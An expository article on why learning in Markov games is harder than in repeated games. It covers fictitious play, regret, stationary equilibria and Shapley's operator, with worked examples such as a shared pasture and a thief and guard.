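# Why learning in Markov games is harder than learning in repeated games

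## Repeated games, Markov games and what a learner is told

Game theory studies decisions in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Research on learning in games looks at players who play many times and adjust to what they observe, instead of working out a solution beforehand. Much of the classical theory deals with repeated games, in which the same payoff table comes up every round. A Markov game has several tables, and the players' actions help decide which one they face next. For example, two firms that compete every year on the same terms play a repeated game, but they play a Markov game if this year's investments determine which firm has the cheaper factory next year. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 as the "stochastic game", and both names remain in use. Learning rules with guarantees in repeated games often lose them in Markov games.

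### One payoff table

A one-shot game has a set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a table of each player's payoff for every action profile, meaning every combination of one action per player. Players may randomise by using a mixed action, which assigns a probability to each of their actions. If they randomise independently, each player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs in the table, weighted by the probability of each action profile.

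*Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2026 tutorial on regret in games, gives the game of chicken as an example. Two drivers approach a crossing from different streets. Stopping earns 0. Going earns 1 if the other driver stops and −5 if both go and crash. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of mixed actions from which no player gains by changing its own action alone. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two, one driver goes and the other stops. In the third, each driver stops with probability 5/6, so they crash with probability 1/36. Going then earns 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 5 = 0, the same as stopping, so neither driver can gain by changing its action.

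A traffic light does better by picking one driver at random to go while the other stops, so each expects 1/2. A driver who decided beforehand to ignore the light and always go would get 1 half the time and −5 the other half, averaging −2. The light therefore produces a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a joint distribution of play in which no player can gain by switching to a fixed action chosen in advance. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but drivers who randomise independently cannot produce this one.

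The CCE is a weak requirement, since the player must decide whether to deviate before hearing its recommendation. Some CCEs even recommend actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the other players do. The CCE is attractive because it can be computed quickly. For a fixed number of players, a linear program finds one, whereas nobody knows a fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general one-shot game, and few expect one. Computer scientists call a problem PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as finding such a Nash equilibrium.

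### Several payoff tables

In a repeated game, the players play the same one-shot game every round. A Markov game adds a state s that everyone sees. The players choose their actions at the same time, and the resulting action profile a gives each player i a stage payoff r_i(s,a) and moves the game to a next state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). Players care about the discounted sum of their stage payoffs. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, is the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. A payoff of 1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9.

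A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy may use anything that has happened so far, such as "copy whatever the other player did last time". A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time. A stationary policy uses only the current state, so its action probabilities are the same whenever that state recurs. A stationary equilibrium is a profile of stationary policies from which no player gains by deviating, whatever the starting state. Every discounted Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has at least one.

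The formula on which everything later depends is the one for the worth of an action profile. Write v_i(s') for player i's continuation value, the expected discounted payoff it will collect from state s' on. Then

Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v_i(s'),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words: the worth to player i of profile a in state s is the payoff it brings now, plus γ times the average continuation value of the next state, with each next state weighted by how likely a makes it. The numbers Q_i(s,a) are Q-values. For a given state they fill a table, and that table defines a one-shot game, the auxiliary game. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, describe players in a Markov game as playing, at each stage, the auxiliary game of the current state.

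The stage payoffs in this table are fixed, but the continuation values change as the players learn. Suppose γ is 0.9, one profile has a stage payoff of 1 and leads to state A, and another has a stage payoff of 0 and leads to state B. If both states have a continuation value of 5, the profiles are worth 5.5 and 4.5. If the players later learn to do better in B and its continuation value rises to 7, the second profile is worth 6.3 and ranks above the first.

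*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example of how much continuation values can change with the players' policies. In a two-player zero-sum game that alternates between two states, with γ = 0.9, the first state is worth 6.711 to the row player under one pair of stationary policies and 4.737 in equilibrium. The gap arises entirely because, in the first pair of policies, the column player does not respond as well as it could.

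With a single state and stationary policies, the difficulty disappears. The term after the plus sign is then the same number in every cell of the table, so it shifts all the payoffs equally without changing how actions compare. In this sense, a repeated game is a Markov game with one state. The policies must be stationary because a player who reacts to history can make tomorrow's payoff depend on today's action even when the table never changes.

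### What the learner observes

Learning rules differ in how much information they need. The most generous assumption is full feedback, where the learner finds out after each round what each of its actions would have earned. At the other end is bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. *Regret, equilibrium, and learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, 2026) covers both for repeated games.

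In a Markov game, a learner may also not know how actions change the state. Ozdaglar and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the model-based setting, players know their own stage payoffs and the transition probabilities, and they see the opponent's actions. In the model-free setting, they see the opponent's actions but don't know their own payoffs or the transition probabilities in advance. In the minimal-information setting, they don't see the opponent's actions either, and may not even know that there is an opponent. Players don't know the opponent's payoffs in any of these settings.

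*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) studies a learner with little information. The learner observes its own action, its loss and the next state, but does not know which actions the opponent has available. The opponent may choose its policy after seeing the learner's policy. After a bad round, the learner cannot tell whether it chose a poor action or the opponent changed its behaviour.

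In independent learning, each player uses only its own observations and payoffs. Players do not communicate or share randomness, so they cannot coordinate through a common signal such as a traffic light.

### Fictitious play

The oldest learning rule in game theory is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950. Each player counts the others' past actions, assumes the others are playing a fixed mixed action with the observed frequencies, and plays a best response to it. The assumption is false, since the others are adapting too, but the rule needs very little memory and no knowledge of the others' payoffs.

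Garrido-Merchán ran this rule on matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. After 20,000 rounds each player had shown heads in 50.25% of rounds, against 50% in equilibrium. Although the frequencies converge, play never settled. Each player showed one side for a long run, then the other for a longer run, and an opponent who knew the rule could have won every round. On a coordination game that pays both players 3 if they both choose the first action, 1 if they both choose the second and 0 otherwise, the same rule settled on the first action immediately.

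These two examples illustrate two classical theorems about fictitious play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies of play approach the set of Nash equilibria. Dov Monderer and Shapley proved the same in 1996 for identical-interest games, in which all players receive the same payoff. Fictitious play does not converge in every game, as Shapley had shown with a counterexample in 1964.

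Even where fictitious play is guaranteed to converge, it can do so extremely slowly. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that in zero-sum games the distance from equilibrium, measured by how much the players could still gain against each other's average play, shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds. Following a counterexample by Wang in 2025, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) that no such rate holds in general. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the distance shrinks only like t^(−1/k). With 20 actions (k = 4), halving the distance takes 16 times as many rounds, and with 76 actions (k = 8) it takes 256 times as many. For potential games, a class that contains the identical-interest games, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists a worst case that is exponentially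 slow.

### Regret

The other classical result covers every repeated game, at the price of a weaker destination. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight, would have earned than the player did. In a repeated game a fixed policy is just a mixed action x that the player uses in every round. If x_t is the player's own mixed action in round t, and y_t stands for what the others did, then after T rounds

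Reg(T) = max over x of Σ [ u(x, y_t) − u(x_t, y_t) ],

with u the player's payoff and the sum over all T rounds. Regret vanishes if Reg(T)/T goes to zero. Rules that achieve this against any sequence of opponents' actions go back to work by James Hannan and David Blackwell in the 1950s.

If every player's average regret Reg(T)/T goes to zero, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs). Average play here means the joint distribution of actions in a round chosen uniformly at random from the T rounds. Under this distribution, a player's expected payoff is its average payoff over the T rounds. If the player instead commits to an action x while the others still follow the distribution, its expected payoff is the average of u(x, y_t), where y_t is the others' actions in round t. Reg(T)/T is therefore the most the player could gain by switching to a fixed action. So if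 no player's regret exceeds R, the distribution is a CCE up to an error of R/T.

How fast R grows depends on where the payoffs come from. Against an arbitrary sequence of payoffs, regret of order √T is unavoidable. But when all players learn in the same game, each player's payoffs change only as fast as the others' mixed actions do, so a learner can partly predict them. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, used this to build a rule under which, with full feedback, every player's regret stays below a constant for all time. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) contains another such rule. The bound that Liu and colleagues give grows with the number of players N like (N+1)²¹, which is about ten billion for two players, though they did not try to make it small. The result is of theoretical interest because it shows that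 average play gets within order 1/T of a CCE in any repeated game, without any player learning another's payoffs.

### What these results rely on

Both results rely on the payoff table being fixed. Past play is then evidence about the decision a player faces now, every round gives information about the same table whatever the players do, and "the best action in hindsight" refers to one table throughout. Both also rely on a player's payoff being linear in its own mixed action, so mixing two actions equally earns the average of their payoffs. Linearity is why fictitious play can always answer with a single unmixed action, and why comparing against fixed actions is enough to bound regret.

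Markov games lack the properties that make learning easier in repeated games. In each state, players face an auxiliary game whose payoffs include the value of later play, so its entries change whenever any player changes its future behavior. A player's payoff is also not linear in the probabilities of its stationary policy, because those probabilities apply again each time the state returns. Suppose staying pays 1 and keeps the game going, while leaving pays 0 and ends it. A player who stays with probability x each round expects x/(1 − γx). With γ at 0.9, always staying is worth 10 and leaving at once is worth 0, but staying with probability one half is worth about 0.91, rather than the 5 that a linear payoff would give. A round spent in one state also gives no direct evidence about how the others act in another, and some actions can make a state permanently unreachable.

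### Repeated games are not easy either

Learning in repeated games is not a solved problem. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled process in a broad class reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single Nash equilibrium.

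One of their examples shows why. Three players have two actions each, and each player wants to mismatch the next one in a circle. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability one half. Slightly altering player 3's payoffs can move player 1's equilibrium probability to any value near one half, while players 2 and 3 stay at one half. The process can settle at the new equilibrium only if player 1 stops adjusting its probability there. But player 1 does not know player 3's payoffs, so it must also stop adjusting at all of these points in the original game, and nothing pulls it back towards one half when it drifts away. The same holds for players 2 and 3, so the equilibrium lacks the pull it needs to be stable.

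The theorem covers only processes that run in continuous time, adjust smoothly and without randomness, and respond only to the current mixed actions. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that learners can avoid the theorem's conclusion by combining random experimentation with some memory. Remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach an equilibrium in unmixed actions wherever one exists. Such rules are very different from fictitious play, because they in effect search until they happen to find an equilibrium and then stop.

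Learning in repeated games is already hard, because the simple rules that theorists would most like to use cannot reach Nash equilibrium in general. Learning in Markov games is harder because we also lose the convergence of fictitious play in zero-sum and identical-interest games, and small regret no longer leads directly to a CCE.

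## A shared pasture: weighing the payoff now against the payoff later

Two farmers graze their animals on one pasture, which is either Rich or Poor. When it is Rich, each farmer cooperates by keeping a small herd or defects by keeping a large one. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 1. The pasture stays Rich if both cooperate and turns Poor otherwise. When it is Poor, both farmers earn 0 whatever they do, and after each round it recovers with probability 1/2. The discount factor γ is 0.8.

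In Rich, defecting always brings a stage payoff 1 higher than cooperating (4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector). If the pasture never changed, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and two farmers with stationary policies would settle on defecting. The Poor state gives them a reason to cooperate. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, describe a player in a Markov game as having to balance the current payoff against moving the state in a good direction, and we can calculate both for the pasture.

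### One pasture, two payoff tables

If both farmers always cooperate, Rich never ends, so it is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 to each. Poor pays nothing now and is followed by Rich or Poor with equal chance, so

v(Poor) = 0.8 × (½ × 15 + ½ × v(Poor)),

which gives 10.

If both players always defect, the payoff in Rich is 2 and the next state is always Poor, so v(Rich) = 2 + 0.8 × v(Poor). Poor is again worth 0.8 times the average of the two values, so it is worth two thirds as much as Rich. The values are about 4.29 for Rich and 2.86 for Poor.

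Each pair of values produces its own auxiliary game in Rich. The table gives one farmer's payoffs; the other's are the mirror image.

| Own action, other's action | Stage payoff | Q-value if both cooperate from then on | Q-value if both defect from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 15 | 6.43 |
| cooperate, defect | 1 | 9 | 3.29 |
| defect, cooperate | 4 | 12 | 6.29 |
| defect, defect | 2 | 10 | 4.29 |

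Defecting dominates in the stage game but in neither auxiliary game. In both auxiliary games, it is better to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so each has a cooperative equilibrium and a defecting one. Under the low values, though, the cooperative equilibrium only just holds, because cooperating gains 0.14 over defecting against a cooperator and loses 1 against a defector.

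A farmer who is unsure what the other will do has to weigh these two cases. Defecting gains 1 now for certain. It costs something later only if the other farmer cooperates, since otherwise the pasture turns Poor anyway. In that case the cost is 0.8 times the gap between v(Rich) and v(Poor). A farmer who expects cooperation with probability p should therefore cooperate if

p × 0.8 × gap ≥ 1.

With the high values, the gap is 5 and cooperating is the better choice when p is at least 1/4. With the low values, the gap is 10/7 and cooperating is better only when p is at least 7/8. If p is between 1/4 and 7/8, two farmers with the same opinion of their neighbour will make opposite choices when one uses the high values and the other uses the low ones.

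The same calculation shows how patient the farmers have to be. For a general γ, the gap under permanent cooperation is 6/(2 − γ). Against a cooperator, defecting once and then returning to cooperation does not raise a farmer's total payoff if γ × 6/(2 − γ) ≥ 1, which means γ ≥ 2/7. In a discounted game, if no single deviation is profitable, longer deviations are not profitable either, so mutual cooperation is a stationary equilibrium whenever γ ≥ 2/7. Mutual defection is a stationary equilibrium at every γ, because a farmer who cooperates alone loses 1 and the next state is still Poor.

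Under permanent defection the gap is only 4/(2 + γ), and that auxiliary game has a cooperative equilibrium only when γ is at least 2/3. So for γ between 2/7 and 2/3, defecting dominates for farmers who have learned to value the pasture as defectors do, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the Markov game.

### Where the learners end up

Suppose each farmer learns by a simplified form of the rule that Ozdaglar and colleagues describe for Markov games. The farmer estimates the value of each state and uses fictitious play in the auxiliary game that these estimates produce. After each pass, the farmer replaces the estimates for both states with the stage payoff from current play plus 0.8 times the estimated value of what follows. Both farmers start out believing the other is equally likely to cooperate or not.

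If all the value estimates start at zero, the auxiliary game is just the stage game, and both farmers defect. After one pass the estimates are 2 for Rich and 0 for Poor. With that gap, each farmer should cooperate if the other does so with probability at least 5/8. But each has now seen the other defect and expects cooperation with probability below one half, so both defect again. The estimates move to 2 and 0.8, then 2.64 and 1.12, then 2.90 and 1.50, and converge to 4.29 and 2.86. The required probability never falls below 5/8, while the observed frequency of cooperation falls toward zero.

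Now suppose the estimates start at 15 and 10, with everything else the same. One half is well above 1/4, so both farmers cooperate. Each earns 3 and the pasture stays Rich. The revised estimate is 3 + 0.8 × 15 = 15, the same as before, so neither farmer sees a reason to change.

High estimates help only if they are higher for Rich than for Poor. Farmers who start at 15 for both states behave exactly like those who start at zero for both, because adding the same constant to every estimate doesn't change the comparison between cooperating and defecting. High estimates also don't help if the farmers think their neighbour is too unlikely to cooperate. If both farmers start at 15 for Rich and 10 for Poor but expect cooperation with probability 1/5, they defect, and a single pass brings both estimates to 10. Defecting then dominates because the estimates are equal.

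The farmers' play determines the value of each state, and those values determine the game they are learning. The farmers who end up defecting have correct beliefs. Rich is worth 4.29 to people who play as they do, and each is right to expect the other to defect, so more rounds of the same play would only confirm what they believe.

If the estimates always keep up with play and both farmers cooperate with probability x, the gap is (2 + x)/(1.4 − 0.8x²), and cooperating and defecting give the same payoff at x ≈ 0.56. Above that point cooperating gives a higher payoff, and if both farmers respond by cooperating more often, the gap widens further. Below it defecting is better, and the gap narrows as they cooperate less. Cooperating with probability of about 0.56 is a stationary equilibrium, but an unstable one for learners of this sort.

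Farmers who always cooperate never see Poor again, so they never test their estimate of its value. If they initially believed Poor was worth 0 when it is worth 10, they would keep believing it. Baudin and Laraki exclude such cases from their convergence theorems by assuming that play can reach every state from every other, whatever the players do. The pasture violates that assumption because joint cooperation keeps it Rich forever.

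### Why the cost of defecting arrives late

Suppose a farmer defects once against a steady cooperator and then goes back to cooperating. The farmer gains 1 immediately. In the next round, its payoff is 0 instead of 3, a loss of 2.4 after discounting. With probability 1/2 the pasture is still Poor a round later, which adds an expected loss of 0.96, then 0.38, and so on, for a total of 4. The farmer is 3 worse off in expectation, but its payoff in the round when it defected reflects only the gain of 1.

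A learner that judged actions only by their immediate payoffs would find that defecting always beats cooperating in Rich. In Poor, both actions earn zero, so the payoffs there would not show that defecting had caused the loss. The learner can connect the loss to defecting only through its value estimates. The estimate for Poor first has to fall below the one for Rich, and the Q-value of defecting in Rich then has to reflect the difference. If the learner updates its estimates in small steps, as reinforcement learning algorithms usually do, this takes many visits to both states.

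Meanwhile the other farmer, who is also learning, sees the defections right away and comes to expect less cooperation. By the time the first farmer's estimates reflect the loss from a Poor pasture, cooperating may no longer prevent one, because the neighbour has stopped cooperating. Even full feedback on stage payoffs would not reveal the long-term loss from defecting, because that loss depends on what both farmers do in future rounds.

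### Populations that copy success

The best-known result on cooperation in games of this kind comes from *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018), which models players who adapt by imitation instead of value learning. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2 in the first state or 1.2 in the second. If both cooperate, the next round takes place in the first state, and otherwise in the second. The second state is less harsh than Poor, because mutual cooperation there still yields a positive payoff and returns the players to the first state in the next round.

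They simulated a population of 100 players. Each player's strategy chose an action from the current state and the previous round's actions, and the player carried out the wrong action one time in a thousand. Everyone played everyone else, and later payoffs counted as much as earlier ones. Then one player compared its payoff with that of another player chosen at random, and was more likely to copy the other's strategy the more the other had earned relative to it. Occasionally a player switched to a random strategy instead. The population soon cooperated almost fully in the two-state game. When the researchers repeated either state alone, cooperation stayed low.

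The strategy behind this result is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if and only if both players did the same thing in the previous round. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one of them defects once. In the two-state game, the defector earns 2, then 0 while both defect, then 0.2 when both cooperate again in the second state. The total is 2.2, compared with 3 for three rounds of cooperation. With the first state alone, the defector would earn 1 in the third round and break even. With the second state alone, it would earn 1.4 by defecting and 0.6 by cooperating. The changing state makes defection unprofitable because the players have to restart cooperation in a worse game.

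It matters a great deal how large the environment's penalties are and which players they fall on. Hilbe and colleagues studied all eight two-state games in which the next state depends only on the number of cooperators. In six of them players spent more time in the better state, but cooperation evolved in only two, those where joint cooperation leads to the better state and joint defection to the worse.

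In another game, four players paid into a common pot, and the factor multiplying the pot depended on how many had cooperated in the previous round. Cooperation reached 90% when any defection dropped the factor to its lowest level, 77% when the factor fell gradually with the number of defectors, and 68% when it stayed high until most players had defected. When the factor never changed, cooperation was 15%.

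The version closest to the pasture has a "timeout" state that gives players no payoff and ends with a fixed probability each round. In that game, always cooperating can be stable, which it never is in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. An intermediate probability of leaving the timeout works best, because a longer timeout leads more populations to cooperate but also makes players lose more payoff after each accidental defection.

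These players imitate others by comparing total payoffs over the whole game, which already include the damage from a worse state, so they don't face the late-cost problem in the same form as the farmers. The simulations show that the environment can make cooperation worth copying, but not whether a player working from its own estimates would learn to cooperate. The strategies also depend on the previous round. *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015) suggests that people's choices do too, since subjects in a laboratory version of a two-state prisoner's dilemma responded to both the state and recent play.

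Knowing the state does not always help players cooperate. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found two-state games in which cooperation evolves only if players know the state, and others in which cooperation is most common if they do not.

### Learners facing collapse

In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) asked how much players must care about the future before they cooperate to prevent an environmental collapse. In *Dynamic Interactions*, Barfuss (2024) describes a two-player version. In the prosperous state, each player can contribute c. The total is multiplied by 1.2 and split equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.6c of its own contribution. Each player who doesn't contribute adds to the risk of collapse. After a collapse, both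 players receive a fixed "collapse impact" each round until the environment recovers, which happens with a small probability whatever they do.

Suppose joint defection brings collapse with probability 0.2 per round, recovery has probability 0.01, and the collapse impact is a loss of c. The formulas in that version then give three regimes:

- Below γ ≈ 0.67, defecting is best whatever the other does. This is the tragedy.
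- Between about 0.67 and 0.91, cooperation and defection are both equilibria, as in the pasture.
- Above about 0.91, cooperating is best even against a defector, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. This is the comedy of the title.

The pasture has no third regime, the comedy, at any γ because its transition rule lets one defector ruin it as surely as two, so cooperating alone achieves nothing. In the collapse model, a lone cooperator halves the risk, which is worth the sacrifice to a patient enough player. The result also depends on how bad collapse is. If the degraded state pays zero instead of a loss, cooperation becomes an equilibrium only above γ ≈ 0.95, and the comedy never occurs. Barfuss and colleagues found that with many actors, the collapse impact per actor at which the regimes change settles at a fixed value that doesn't depend on the public good's multiplier.

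To see whether learners follow these incentives, they used actor-critic learning, in which one part of the learner estimates how good each state is and the other makes actions that did better than estimated more likely. In *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023), Barfuss reports that if collapse is severe enough, changing how much agents care about the future can alone turn a tragedy into a setting where they mostly learn to cooperate.

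This test favours the learners, because the equations assume that each one gathers a lot of experience between adjustments and so adjusts to averages instead of noisy single rounds. Delayed losses are then much less of a problem, because the learner waits for them before adjusting. The method goes back to Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*. Even under this assumption, they found two-player games with several states where learning cycled or became chaotic.

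*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) examines how learners' starting policies affect cooperation in a game with the pasture's structure: a prisoner's dilemma in the prosperous state, a degraded state that pays zero after any defection, and recovery with a fixed probability. When learners rarely tried actions at random, they reached cooperation from only about half of all starting policies, and a strong enough initial leaning towards defection prevented it. This is close to what the break-even point of 0.56 suggests, though the payoffs differ from the pasture's. More random exploration helped cooperation recover. It keeps each learner's probability of cooperating above zero, and near the break-even point a few chance cooperations can be enough to tip the other player towards cooperating.

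*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports a better result for the two-state game of Hilbe and colleagues. Learners who saw only the current state started from defection and consistently learned to cooperate in both states. Unlike in the pasture, players can repair the bad state by cooperating in it, so they have something to learn there too.

Cooperating in both states is an equilibrium only if γ exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the difference between the two states' benefits. With Hilbe and colleagues' benefits of 2 and 1.2 and a cost of 1, γ would have to exceed 1.25, which is impossible. Cooperating only in the good state requires γ above just 0.5, but then a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. At those payoffs, cooperation can recover from mistakes only if players remember each other's actions as well as knowing the state.

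## Why the usual target is a stationary equilibrium

Most theorists of learning in Markov games aim for stationary equilibria, in which players choose actions based only on the current state. This restriction can rule out cooperation that depends on players remembering each other's actions. One reason for accepting it is that a player gains nothing from memory if the other players don't use theirs.

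### Memory does not help against stationary opponents

If every player but one uses a stationary policy, the remaining player's stage payoff and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and that player's own action. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, points out that this player faces a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with a single player. David Blackwell proved that every such process with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every state, even among policies that use the whole history.

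The proof starts from a number w(s) for each state that satisfies

w(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) w(s') ].

Exactly one set of numbers satisfies this, and a player who always picks an action that attains the maximum expects w(s) from state s. No other policy does better, even if its choices depend on the whole history of play. Since no action beats the maximum, the expected stage payoff in each round t is at most the expected value of w(s_t) − γ w(s_{t+1}). When we weight the rounds by 1, γ, γ² and so on and add them up, the second term of each round cancels the first term of the next, so the total is at most w(s_0), the value of the starting state.

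Against a neighbour who always cooperates, the pasture with γ = 0.8 is worth 15 starting from Rich and 10 starting from Poor. Each defection loses the farmer 3 whenever it happens, so defecting in every tenth round, or only after a long run of cooperation, is worse than always cooperating.

Ozdaglar and colleagues define a stationary equilibrium by comparing a player's policy only with other stationary policies. This is enough because, by Blackwell's theorem, if no stationary deviation improves the player's payoff, no history-dependent deviation does either.

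A stationary equilibrium is also subgame-perfect. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, define a subgame-perfect equilibrium as a profile that forms a Nash equilibrium after any history, including histories that never occur if everyone follows it. This excludes empty threats, such as a firm's threat to sell at a loss forever if a rival enters its market. After any history in a Markov game, the players face the same game again, starting from the current state. Stationary policies depend only on that state, and a stationary equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium from every starting state, so it is also one after every history.

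### Shapley's result for zero-sum games

In an equilibrium, every player must reply well to the others, so one player's good reply to fixed opponents is not enough. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, proved that such an equilibrium exists in two-player zero-sum stochastic games. The same article introduced what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game.

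A one-shot zero-sum game has a value. This is the largest expected payoff the first player can guarantee, and it equals the smallest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. Write val[M] for the value of a table M. Shapley's operator T takes a guess v(s) at the value of each state to the first player and returns a new guess:

(Tv)(s) = val[ r(s,·) + γ Σ p(s'|s,·) v(s') ].

The table in brackets is the auxiliary game that the guess produces.

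The operator brings any two guesses closer together. If two tables differ by at most d in every cell, their values differ by at most d, because a mixed action that guarantees some payoff in one table guarantees at least that payoff minus d in the other. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their averages over next states also differ by at most d, and discounting multiplies that difference by γ. The auxiliary tables therefore differ by at most γd in every cell, and so their values differ by at most γd.

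Therefore only one guess can be a fixed point, meaning that T leaves it unchanged. Two different fixed points at distance d would have to be within γd of each other, which is impossible. Applying T repeatedly leads to the fixed point from any starting guess, and after n steps the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error.

The fixed point is the value of the Markov game. Suppose the first player uses a stationary policy that plays an optimal mixed action of the auxiliary game in every state. Then the expected value of r_t + γ v(s_{t+1}) is at least v(s_t) whatever the second player does. The sum cancels as before, so the first player's expected return is at least v(s_0), even if the second player remembers the whole history. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that the second player has a stationary policy that keeps the first player's expected return to at most v(s_0).

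As an example, suppose a thief chooses each night between a store with 1 to steal and a store with 3, while a guard watches one of them. If they choose the same store, the guard catches the thief and the game ends. Otherwise the thief takes the loot at the guard's expense, and both play again the next night. Let γ be 0.8, and let v be the value of the game to a thief who is still free. The auxiliary table pays 0 if they choose the same store, and 1 + 0.8v or 3 + 0.8v if they don't, so

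Tv = (1 + 0.8v)(3 + 0.8v) / (4 + 1.6v).

Starting from 0, the operator gives 0.75, 1.11, 1.27, 1.34 and 1.37, and approaches 1.40. Starting from 10, it gives 4.95, 2.90, 2.04 and 1.68, and also approaches 1.40. The first sequence is also the value of the game with one night left, two nights left, and so on. In a one-night game, the thief should try the richer store with probability 25%. In the full game this rises to 34%, because staying free is worth the same whichever store the thief robs, so the difference between the stores matters relatively less.

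The players don't need to solve the auxiliary games exactly. Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* shows that a player who falls short of the optimum by at most ε in each state's auxiliary game, built from the true values, loses at most ε/(1 − γ) overall, which is 5ε when γ = 0.8.

### Why general-sum games needed a different proof

Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi proved independently in 1964 that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium. They could not extend Shapley's argument, because a general-sum one-shot game has no single value. Different equilibria of the same game can give a player different payoffs, and a small change in the payoffs can create or destroy an equilibrium.

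Both problems occur in the pasture. When γ is 0.8 and the farmers value Rich at 15 and Poor at 10, the auxiliary game in Rich has a cooperative equilibrium worth 15 and a defecting one worth 10, so the game has no single value. Suppose we always choose the better equilibrium. If the estimated gap between Rich and Poor is slightly below 1.25, defecting dominates, and the equilibrium payoff is 2 + 0.8 v(Poor). If the gap is slightly above 1.25, the cooperative equilibrium appears, with a payoff 2 higher. A tiny difference between two estimates can therefore grow to 2, whereas Shapley's operator would have reduced it.

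The general proof works with policies instead of values. Sorin's version starts with any profile x of stationary policies and computes each player's expected payoff from each state if everyone follows x. These payoffs are the continuation values in the auxiliary games, and B(x) is the set of all profiles that are best replies to x in those games. If x is in B(x), then in every state each player's mixed action is a best reply to the others', and the continuation values are the ones x produces, so x is a stationary equilibrium.

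Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some x belongs to its own B(x) if three conditions hold. First, the set of profiles must be closed, bounded and convex, which it is. Second, each B(x) must be non-empty and convex, and it is convex because any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Third, if a sequence of profiles and their best replies converges, the limit of the replies must be a best reply to the limit of the profiles. This holds because discounted payoffs change continuously with the policies.

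Kakutani's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no procedure for reaching it. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that Shapley's iteration has no counterpart in general-sum games. Each step would have to find an equilibrium of every auxiliary game, which is already PPAD-hard for a single payoff table, and choose one when there are several. Even with a fixed rule for choosing, the policies can cycle forever.

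### A target that learners can estimate

A stationary policy takes little space to write down. A player needs m − 1 probabilities for a state with m actions, so a farmer's policy for the pasture is two numbers, one of which has no effect. A history-dependent policy needs a separate entry for every possible history. Two farmers with two actions each can produce 1,048,576 sequences of play in ten rounds, and the number quadruples with each further round. Over an infinite horizon, no finite list of numbers describes every such policy.

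Learners also have to work out what the others are doing. If the neighbour's policy is stationary, a farmer can count how often the neighbour cooperated in all the rounds when the pasture was Rich. In the learning rule of Ozdaglar and colleagues, each player keeps a separate estimate for each state, and the weight of a new observation depends on how many times play has visited that state, so a player who reaches a rarely visited state late in the game still learns a lot from what the opponent does there. Counting works only for states that keep coming up, so Ozdaglar and colleagues assume that play visits every state infinitely often.

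A farmer cannot learn the neighbour's fully history-dependent policy by counting how often the neighbour takes each action after each history, because each history occurs at most once in a single run of play. To learn anything, the farmer has to treat some histories as alike. Stationary policies group histories by the current state. A learner who suspects that the neighbour reacts to the last round can add that round's actions to the state, though this makes the game larger.

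### Maskin and Tirole's case

Economists usually call a stationary equilibrium of a Markov game a Markov perfect equilibrium. In applied work, the modeller often chooses the states, but Maskin and Tirole derived them from the game itself. They put two histories in the same group if each player has the same preferences about how to continue after both, provided that the other players also treat the two histories alike. The states are the groups in the coarsest grouping with this property. In a repeated game, all histories fall into one group because the players face the same payoff table after every history.

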